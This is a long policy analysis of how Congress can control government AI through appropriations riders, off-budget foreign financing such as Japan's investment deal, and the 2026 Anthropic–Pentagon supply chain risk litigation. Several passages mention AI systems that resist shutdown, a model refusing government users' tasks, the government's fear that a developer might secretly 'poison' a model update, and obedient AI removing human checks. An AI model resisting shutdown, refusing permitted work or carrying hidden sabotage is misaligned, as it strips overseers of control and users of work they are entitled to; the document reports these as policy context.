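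A year-long continuing resolution, a stopgap law that normally extends the previous year's funding and conditions, had become more likely. It would fund the Pentagon without the new AI limits unless Congress added them. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when a new Congress meets. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Democrats will take control of the committees on 3 January 2027. They could then reintroduce the proposals, including Foushee's.

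Congress can also attach AI limits to the money for civilian agencies. In May 2026, Republican Paul Gosar and Democrat James Walkinshaw each offered amendments to the bill that funds the Department of Veterans Affairs. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose to establish AI guardrails for VA in FY27 funding* (2026) describes proposals to limit AI tools that make decisions or lack the department's approval. The department could check whether a tool is on an approved list much more easily than whether a model can resist shutdown.

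### What a funding ban can miss

Even a ban on lethal force without human judgment may allow more than its wording suggests. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from an existing Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The directive also lets the department waive its review of new weapons in urgent cases, and it is unclear from the Senate text whether those waivers would still be allowed.

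A ban that depends on the Secretary of Defense finding a system dangerous has another weakness. The Secretary runs the department that wants the system and could decline to make that finding. Foushee's amendment would require him to reassess past findings at least every two years and report to Congress annually, but Congress would still rely on his department's tests.

A funding ban may not stop secret spending either. Foushee's amendment says that it would not limit the Secretary's authority to conduct lawful foreign intelligence activities, a field Congress also exempted in 2003. If the Pentagon's lawyers read that clause broadly, an agency could argue that it may still use a banned system for intelligence work. Members with access to classified budgets could object, but outside experts could not check the agency's claim.

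General-purpose software creates a problem that Congress did not face with Poindexter's office. The Pentagon might get a language model as one feature of an office software subscription and pay for it from an operating account that isn't labelled as AI spending. A rider on a named research programme would not cover that purchase, while a rider on all the department's funds would, but officials would first have to know that the subscription included the model.

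Congress ran into this difficulty in the 2026 authorisation act, which orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems. The act counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and leaves out systems used solely for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but officials would also have to examine many more ordinary products.

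A rider's wording also determines which money it covers. The Trump administration asked for $350 billion of its fiscal 2027 defence budget through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. The request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. A ban on "funds appropriated by this Act" in the annual defence bill would not cover that money, but Foushee's wording would, because it extends to funds "otherwise made available" for the department. Gifts and foreign money raise a different question because Congress may not have appropriated them.

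A rider can also expire, because American courts presume that a clause in an appropriations act lasts only one fiscal year. In *Auburn Housing Authority v. Martinez*, a federal appeals court applied this rule to a housing provision that covered funds in "this Act or any other Act" and even included the word "hereafter". Section 8131 used similar language without "hereafter", so a court could well have decided that it expired at the end of September 2004 unless Congress renewed it.

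People outside government often cannot get a court to enforce a rider, because they must show that the spending has harmed them personally. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that a taxpayer could not sue to make the government publish the CIA's accounts. Someone who suspected a secret AI system of analysing their messages would face a similar obstacle, since they would need evidence that it had.

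Courts can enforce a rider when the spending harms an identifiable person. Congress barred the Justice Department from using its funds to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court held that defendants could invoke that rider to block their own prosecutions if they had fully complied with state law. Defendants know exactly what the government is doing and that they are its target. People affected by a contract for AI software usually don't, although a company that lost the contract might have grounds to sue.

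War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress cannot itself enforce statutory limits on an unwilling executive and has to rely on appropriations, oversight and impeachment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, has found in several opinions that the second Trump administration broke appropriations laws, but the appropriations committees have largely not acted on these findings. An agency has much less reason to obey a rider if it doesn't expect Congress to cut its budget the following year.

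Even a rider that officials fully obey covers only what the government builds, buys or uses. Under Foushee's amendment, the Pentagon could not operate an AI system that resists shutdown, but a company could still train one with its investors' money and sell it to other customers. The ban might discourage a developer that wanted the Pentagon's business, but that incentive is weak for the largest developers because Pentagon contracts are small compared with their other income. Congress could close Poindexter's office by refusing to fund it because the office had no other customers.

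## How can a government pay for AI projects outside its budget?

A president who cannot get money from Congress can ask someone else to pay. Members of Ronald Reagan's National Security Council staff did this in the 1980s for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress had restricted American aid to the rebels through funding riders known as the Boland amendments. The first, in 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. The strictest, in October 1984, barred every American agency involved in intelligence from supporting the Contras' military operations, directly or indirectly.

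The officials replaced the funding with money from foreign governments and private donors, including about $32 million from Saudi Arabia. The officials also secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping this would help free American hostages in Lebanon, and passed some of the proceeds to the Contras. Much of the money went through "the Enterprise", an organisation that looked private but that the officials controlled. They believed the Boland amendments covered only money that Congress had appropriated, and Congress had not appropriated this money.

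A joint House and Senate committee rejected that theory in 1987, warning that it would let a president raise money abroad for armies, weapons or domestic programmes that Congress had refused to fund. The committee accepted that Reagan could have urged other governments to give money directly to the Contras. But the law forbade American officials to receive the money and decide how to spend it, even through a nominally private company.

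Prosecutors convicted two leading figures, Oliver North and John Poindexter (Poindexter later ran Total Information Awareness). Appeals courts reversed both convictions because testimony the men had given Congress under immunity might have tainted the evidence. The reversals spared the two men punishment but did not weaken the committee's view of the spending power.

### The rules against outside money

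The main statute, the Miscellaneous Receipts Act of 1849, requires an official who receives money for the government from any source to deposit it in the Treasury. Under the Appropriations Clause, nobody can then spend it without a law. A related rule, the anti-augmentation principle, forbids an agency to enlarge its budget with outside money or free benefits unless a statute allows it.

The Federal Aviation Administration tried to get around these rules to pay for buses at Dulles airport, near Washington. It waived some landing fees for airlines that paid into a separate trust fund, and the fund bought the buses. In this way the agency added about $3 million to its budget without asking Congress. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled that the fees belonged to the Treasury.

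Congress has made exceptions by letting certain agencies accept gifts, but permission to accept a gift doesn't always include permission to spend it. During a government shutdown in October 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would use $130 million from the billionaire Timothy Mellon to pay troops. Just Security's *How to End the Shadow Budget* argues that the Pentagon could lawfully accept the donation but not spend it on salaries. The administration did not disclose whether it had spent any of the money.

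An agency could try to avoid the Act by telling the payer to send the money straight to someone else. The doctrine of constructive receipt is meant to prevent this by treating money as received by the government if the government effectively controls its use, even if no official ever holds it. In applying the doctrine, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law, asks whether the government keeps control after it signs the agreement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) looks more broadly at how much practical influence the government had over where the money went.

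In 2006, OLC applied its narrower test to the settlement of a trade dispute over Canadian timber. Canada agreed to pay $450 million to a private foundation, which would distribute it to causes in the United States named in the agreement. OLC found no violation, because the American government had no say over the money once the settlement took effect. GAO's approach would have given more weight to the government's part in choosing the causes.

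The difference could determine whether an AI project is lawful. Suppose the Justice Department drops a case against a chip company on condition that the company gives a university laboratory $50 million of computing time. If the department has no further role, OLC would probably allow the deal. GAO might treat the computing time as the government's, particularly if the laboratory had nothing to do with the case. Executive branch officials normally follow OLC, so its narrower test applies in practice unless Congress or a court intervenes.

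### Which presidential powers need Congress's money?

A more general theory in constitutional law separates powers that a president can exercise alone from powers that need staff, equipment or money. A president needs none of these to veto a bill or pardon a prisoner, so Congress cannot block those powers by refusing to fund them, and presidents may accept outside help in using them. Fighting a war, enforcing the law and paying benefits depend on resources that Congress provides, so Congress can limit those resources and forbid substitutes. On this view, a president could use a donated AI model to sort pardon applications, but not to run a surveillance programme that Congress had declined to fund.

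The theory also holds that outside money becomes subject to Congress's limits once a president controls it. The historical record mostly supports this. When Congress let the army's funding lapse in 1877, President Rutherford Hayes asked whether private citizens could pay the soldiers. His attorney general advised against it, partly because the government would feel obliged to repay those citizens. A century later, the Justice Department concluded that undercover FBI agents had to hand their winnings from illegal card games to the Treasury. Congress had to change the law before the bureau could use such money to cover an operation's costs.

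Other cases fit the theory less well. George Washington spent military funds unlawfully to suppress a tax revolt in 1794, though he reported it to Congress afterwards and asked for its approval. Diplomacy is also a poor fit, because embassies and envoys cost money, yet presidents of both parties have ignored funding limits on it. A president who wants foreign money for AI infrastructure could describe the arrangement as diplomacy. The Iran-Contra committee drew a more useful distinction for this case, under which a president may persuade a foreign government to spend money but may not control the spending. The theory leaves unclear how much influence amounts to control.

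### Japan's $550 billion and South Korea's $200 billion

Japan agreed to finance up to $550 billion of American projects in return for lower tariffs. Under the Government of Japan's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which the two governments signed on 4 September 2025, a committee chaired by the US Commerce Secretary recommends projects after consulting officials from both countries, and the American president selects them. Eligible sectors include artificial intelligence, semiconductors and energy. Japan then has at least 45 business days to pay into an account that the Commerce Department specifies. For each investment, the United States sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that it or its designee manages.

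Japan can decline to fund a project, but the United States may then raise tariffs, and Japan loses part of its income from the investments. Suppose Japan has put $1 billion into a plant with a 20-year life, at an agreed interest rate of 5%. In the first year, the two governments split the plant's cash equally until each has received $100 million, which is $50 million in interest plus $50 million for one-twentieth of the original investment. The United States takes 90% of anything above that. If the plant produces $300 million, Japan gets $110 million and the United States gets $190 million, before American taxes.

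Japan has the right to refuse to pay for another project, but the president can make refusing costly. If Japan refuses, the calculation no longer includes the interest. The equal split then ends once each side has received $50 million, so Japan gets $70 million and the United States gets $230 million. These terms last until the American side's extra income equals the amount Japan refused to pay.

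Just Security's *The $550 Billion Shadow Budget* (2025) argues that the arrangement breaks four laws. It considers the money government money because the president picks the projects and the United States manages the companies. Spending it without an appropriation therefore violates the Constitution, failing to deposit it in the Treasury violates the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, and committing it violates the Antideficiency Act. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 also forbids agencies to create corporations to do their work without authorisation from Congress, which the Commerce Department lacks.

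The administration could defend the Japanese deal by citing OLC's 2006 opinion on the timber settlement, but the two deals differ on the point that mattered most to OLC. The American government gave up control of Canada's money when the timber settlement took effect, whereas its control over each project under the Japanese deal begins after the signing.

Officials have described the deal in ways that are hard to reconcile. The memorandum calls it an "administrative understanding" that creates no legally binding rights or obligations and should not conflict with either country's laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Drives Forward Billions in Investments from Japan* (2025) presented it as an investment commitment that would revive American industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a television interview, quoted in Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the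 face of US*, "Whatever Donald Trump wants to build, the Japanese will finance it for him." Tokyo stresses that $550 billion is a ceiling and that both governments assess each proposal, according to Fakti.bg's *Japan is targeting future investments in the US towards energy*.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the deal, points out that Trump does not have $550 billion in cash to direct as he likes. Japan is providing equity, loans and guarantees through its public finance institutions, so the total is a poor guide to how much money the president controls. A guarantee, for example, may persuade a private bank to lend without Japan paying anything.

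But that structure does not resolve the legal objection, because a government can control borrowed money too. Who manages the borrowing company matters more. If Japan lent directly to a private power company after hearing the president's recommendation, the deal would resemble the persuasion that the Iran-Contra committee accepted. A deal looks much more like government spending if a company managed by the United States borrows the money, builds what the president selected and divides the profits. The critics' case is strongest for investments that follow the memorandum's plan closely.

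In an agreement on 14 November 2025, South Korea committed $200 billion under what Just Security describes as essentially the same model as Japan's. Reports from the negotiations described a committee led by the Commerce Secretary and an equal split of profits. The same legal objections would apply if American officials choose the projects and manage the money. Just Security names no AI project that the Korean money would pay for, so the link to AI is better documented for Japan.

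### What has the money bought for AI developers?

So far, Japan's money has mainly gone towards electricity. The largest project is a gas-fired power station in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. In a fact sheet, the Department of Energy (2026) said Japan would provide $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, as part of a plan to power a 10-gigawatt data-centre development. SB Energy, an American affiliate of SoftBank, is developing the campus.

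The intended user is OpenAI. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) puts the company's share at 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, with Nvidia providing credit support for part of it. OpenAI is also an investor in SB Energy, which will lease it the site. Japan is therefore financing power for a frontier developer's data centre through a deal that Congress did not vote on. None of the documented Japanese loans goes to OpenAI itself, but OpenAI can't use the campus without electricity. Outside finance for the power station also means SB Energy has to raise less money itself.

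The loans so far are much smaller than the headline figure. JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026) records a loan of about $630 million, signed on 17 April, from the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) to a US company, Japan Invest 3 LLC. According to Mint, private banks are lending another $1.26 billion, which a Japanese state agency insures. Together the loans cover about 6% of the power station's estimated cost.

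The project's operator, power seller and exact location are still uncertain. Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant* reported that the Commerce Department named SB Energy as the power station's operator in February 2026. But SB Energy's securities filings, quoted by Mint, say that the operator and power seller have not been finally chosen. The Department of Energy said it was leasing federal land to an SB Energy affiliate for the data-centre campus, but a federal permitting notice from SB Energy puts the data centres next to the department's site. A JBIC screening form describes the power station as covering about 2,000 acres, some of it private land and some within the former enrichment site.

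WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* reported both the $33 billion from the Japanese deal and remarks by Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary. Walsh said that the development involved no public dollars and that the data-centre developer was paying for the power generation. The two are consistent if SB Energy pays for the power station over time through its electricity bills. However, a Japanese state bank is supplying part of the money, and the American government is supplying land.

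Japan is also financing gas-fired power stations in Texas and Pennsylvania through its state bank, JBIC. JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in Texas, United States* (2026) gives the bank's loan as about $739 million, and its *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in Pennsylvania, United States* (2026) gives the other as about $801 million. The bank signed both on 7 August. Including loans from private banks, the power company NextEra had received $3.3 billion for the two projects, its spokesman told Mint. Mint reports that both stations should supply AI data centres but names no developer that has agreed to use them. NextEra is expected to build and operate the stations, with ownership eventually passing to the government.

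The loans for all three power stations total about $5.2 billion, less than 1% of Japan's ceiling. Government ownership would make the legal problem harder to dismiss, because the United States would acquire valuable property that Congress had not paid for. Ownership would also give officials some influence over the data centres that depend on the power.

Chips have played a much smaller part. The first package of three projects, agreed in February 2026, included an estimated $600 million factory for synthetic diamonds, which manufacturers use to process semiconductor and other components. *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026) reported that Japan's trade minister said in September that AI and chips would feature heavily in the next round. The minister also told Nikkei Asia that the next major projects would focus on energy, so the emphasis may remain on powering data centres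 rather than equipping them.

The Supreme Court has since weakened the threat behind the deal. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it overturned some of the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Japan still signed the Texas and Pennsylvania loans in August, perhaps because it feared tariffs under other laws or wanted the contracts the projects could bring to Japanese manufacturers.

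### Government stakes in chip companies

The administration has also sought a financial interest in companies that make or design chips. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of Intel. According to the Cato Institute, the money came from grants that the Biden administration had awarded Intel under the CHIPS and Science Act but not fully paid, and from a programme to make chips for the Pentagon. Congress had therefore appropriated the money, and the dispute is over whether a law that funds grants also lets the government buy shares.

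The administration generally relies on the Pentagon's existing powers to support defence suppliers, and on repurposed funds, to take equity stakes in companies. Cato counted stakes in 12 private companies, including mineral producers. It considers the government's authority to own shares under those powers unsettled. If the government later sells its Intel shares, the Miscellaneous Receipts Act would ordinarily require it to deposit the proceeds in the Treasury. An agency would need a statute to keep the money and use it to buy shares in an AI developer.

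In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 25% of the sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a direct charge on those sales was legally risky. Trump instead imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, citing section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The government can collect the tariff when foreign-made chips enter the United States, before the companies send them on to China.

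Tariff revenue goes to the Treasury and Congress decides how to spend it, so a tariff does not give the president a private fund. The risk is that a government earning a quarter of the value of chip sales has a financial reason to approve the exports, even when its security officials have doubts.

### How Congress could regain control

Congress could make the Japanese and Korean deals lawful by authorising them. Just Security proposes a statute that would set public criteria for choosing projects, require competition, put all receipts into the Treasury and have GAO audit each investment company. Japan would keep its share of the profits, and Congress would have a say in which data centres or power stations the money supports. The president would lose much of the freedom that makes the present arrangement attractive to him, so he might veto the bill.

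Just Security also proposes changes to the general rules on outside money. Congress would write constructive receipt into the Miscellaneous Receipts Act and bar agencies from directing unappropriated funds after signing an agreement. Agencies would have to give at least 45 days' notice of large gifts and settlements, and officials who knowingly broke the Act could face criminal penalties. The notice requirement may be the most useful, because Congress has more options before a company orders turbines or pours concrete. Criminal penalties may add little, since prosecutors are not known to have used the ones in the Antideficiency Act.

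Domestic support for data centres could escape close scrutiny too. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Secretary to launch an initiative to support data-centre projects financially, possibly through loans, guarantees and agreements to buy their output. AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* proposes that Congress bring all such support into the appropriations process, where it could attach conditions. These could include safety requirements for the AI developers that use the data centres.

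A funding rider could work even without settling who owns the foreign money. Congress pays the salaries of the Commerce Department employees who have to assess projects, draft contracts and manage the investment companies, and it could forbid the department to use any of its funds for that work. The department might get around such a ban because the memorandum lets either government recover reasonable out-of-pocket expenses from the investment companies. The rider would need to cover those reimbursements as well.

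### Could cheap AI labour weaken the power of the purse?

A ban on paying staff works only while a programme needs many people to run it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that replacing officials and soldiers with AI would remove some existing checks on governments. Human officials can refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly, as several South Korean commanders did during the country's 2024 constitutional crisis, but AI systems trained simply to obey might do neither. Large bureaucracies also limit leaders just by being slow and hard to direct.

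Forethought's argument is about obedience and friction. Applying it to budgets is an inference, though a fairly direct one. As an invented example, suppose a surveillance programme needs 1,000 analysts who cost $150,000 a year each. That annual total of $150 million is hard to hide from the committees that approve the agency's budget. If AI could do the same work for $5 million, officials might pay for it from a general software account or ask a friendly company to donate it. The saving would depend on how much checking the AI's work needed.

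Cheap AI could also blur the constitutional distinction between powers that need Congress's resources and those that don't. A president cannot personally examine millions of tax records, which is one reason law enforcement depends on Congress for money. With a capable AI model and access to the records, a handful of aides might be able to examine them all. This too is an inference. Congress could reply that the records, computers and buildings still belong to the government, and that it can restrict their use no matter how few people are involved.

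AI labour would not be free either, because somebody has to supply the chips and electricity. A company that runs the model could also refuse the work or report it. Forethought also notes that AI systems can automatically create records that other software could check for suspicious behaviour. If Congress required agencies to keep those records and gave GAO access to them, GAO could monitor an automated programme even when its budget was too small to attract attention.

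## What happens when a government withholds contracts from a developer?

Congress sets the Pentagon's budget, but officials choose which AI companies to buy from and on what terms. Early in 2026 they used that power to try to change Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. When the company refused, the Trump administration told every federal agency to stop using its products and told defence contractors to stop doing business with it. Two courts have since reached opposite results on whether officials could label Anthropic a security risk.

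### How the dispute began

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

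These limits were only promises, because Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might never have found out.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department insisted that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets without human supervision, and that surveillance law was written before AI expanded what was possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

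On 9 January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy by instructing the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would then have contradicted his order.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the department would be forcing Anthropic to supply a product that it was also threatening to treat as too dangerous to use.

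Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal papers on 3 March. They relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close here".

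### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
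| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the section 3252 designation and the wider orders on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. Lin's injunction stayed in force because it covered different orders, although the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) described the D.C. Circuit's decision as undoing it.

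In her final ruling, Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she objected to the penalties that went beyond that choice. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and not a company's open argument over a contract. The government replied that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later version of Claude if it didn't get its way. Lin found no basis for this fear, because the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, and because many other software suppliers could also tamper with an update.

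Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Nobody in the government's records had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public, and Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's statement. In his memo, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years while praising the product.

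The process was also faulty. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the penalties took effect, and Lin found no emergency that justified this. The law required Hegseth to consider milder measures, but the records contained no discussion of any. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth used one by Michael. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic.

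A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the 2018 act applied only to suppliers with bad motives. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier manipulates a product by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the reason. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

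This reading could apply broadly. For example, a mapping company that openly designs its software to blur hospitals could count as a supply chain risk if the Pentagon wanted to see the hospitals.

The majority noted that Claude had refused tasks that government users requested. Lin's order describes one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice. The appeals court was more concerned about the effect such refusals could have in combat. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

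The two courts also saw the motive differently. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. This is more convincing for the designation he was reviewing than for the broader orders. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms has a reason to remove the product from its own systems, but no comparable reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude to write advertisements for civilian customers.

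The majority found the Pentagon's procedure adequate because Anthropic received prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination behind it until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the 2018 act to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her objection matters most for bargaining, because a supplier that rejects a buyer's terms normally loses only that buyer's business but could now lose other customers too.

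On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former defence secretary Leon Panetta, former security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request.

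On 18 November, the administration opposed Anthropic's request for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings favourable to the executive.

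Until a court or the Pentagon changes the designation, contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the department. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for companies that rely on Anthropic. But the ruling does not stop civilian agencies from using Claude, or defence contractors from using it for other customers.

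### What did the dispute cost Anthropic?

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $14 billion in February 2026, so losing the full amount would have cut its revenue by about 0.7%. By the third quarter its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, and the share had fallen to about 0.15%. Anthropic might never have received the full amount, because the agreement's ceiling did not commit the Pentagon to spend anything.

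It is unclear when the company lost this money. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice, but in the California case the government argued that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

The ban on contractors threatened much more revenue. Suppose a defence company earns $500 million a year from the Pentagon and spends $5 million on Claude. If it has to choose between them, it will give up Claude, even if it prefers Claude to every alternative. The Pentagon can therefore cost Anthropic $5 million in sales to another customer. If enough contractors did the same, Anthropic could lose far more than its own agreement with the Pentagon was worth.

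Lin's order records early signs of this. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would eliminate 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported in October that the company said the blacklisting had already cost it billions in lost business. These estimates come from Anthropic, which had a reason to emphasise its losses in court.

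Hegseth's original wording could have done even more damage. Amazon sells to the military, invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. A ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic would have forced Amazon to give up either its military business or one of its largest AI customers. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* noted that Amazon's share price barely moved, which suggests that investors did not expect the order to survive. They were right to doubt its legal basis, but a government that could enforce such an order would control much more of a developer's funding than its own contracts provide.

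Anthropic's rapid growth later in 2026 does not show that the ban was harmless. Suppose its annualised revenue reached $68 billion but would have reached $72 billion without the dispute. The dispute would have reduced annualised revenue by $4 billion, even though revenue was almost five times as high as in February. Lin's injunction also blocked the broadest restrictions after less than a month, so most of the growth happened without them.

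The dispute may also have won Anthropic some customers. A boycott of OpenAI helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store in early March. Working out the net effect would require estimating how many people and companies bought or avoided Claude because of the dispute.

The threat did not make Anthropic accept the two uses it had refused. In the terms of the earlier model of withheld funding, the company could easily replace the Pentagon's money, and Amodei said giving in would violate its principles. Ordinary bargaining had achieved more than the threat did, since Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions to get the new deployment.

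The pressure could still affect other suppliers. Several trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller developer that gets half its income from defence work would have much more to lose by refusing than Anthropic did.

### How the Pentagon filled the gap

The Pentagon had little difficulty finding other companies willing to sell it AI models. Google, OpenAI and xAI already had agreements the same size as Anthropic's. Michael called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days before Anthropic's deadline, and they had a rough framework within a day. OpenAI announced a deal hours after Hegseth's post. Understanding AI argues that having OpenAI as an alternative made it easier for Michael to take a hard line with Anthropic.

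Altman said the Pentagon had agreed not to use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which sounded like the terms it had denied Anthropic. But the published wording was weaker. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already "requires human control". It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities.

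Relying on existing law is a problem because officials may interpret it in their own favor. In 2021 The Hill reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' smartphone location data without a warrant, believing it did not need one for data that anyone could buy. If the Pentagon asked an OpenAI model to search such a database, officials could say they were complying with both the law and the contract.

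After public criticism, OpenAI announced amendments on 2 March under which the Pentagon will not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use its services. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, warns that the word "intentionally" may leave a gap. An analyst studying a foreign target might collect information about Americans along the way, and the two sides could disagree over whether that counted as intentional.

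OpenAI puts more trust in its technical controls. It says it will run its models only in the cloud, monitor how the military uses them, train them to refuse problematic requests and involve its own security-cleared staff. These controls could be more effective than Anthropic's contract terms because OpenAI might detect a violation as it happens. But they also increase OpenAI's legal exposure. The D.C. Circuit later ruled that training a model to refuse tasks could make its developer a supply chain risk, and its reasoning isn't specific to Anthropic.

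xAI had a deal with few restrictions. Altman told his staff that he expected at least one rival to promise the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want." A developer that insists on limits therefore has to consider what its least demanding competitor will accept.

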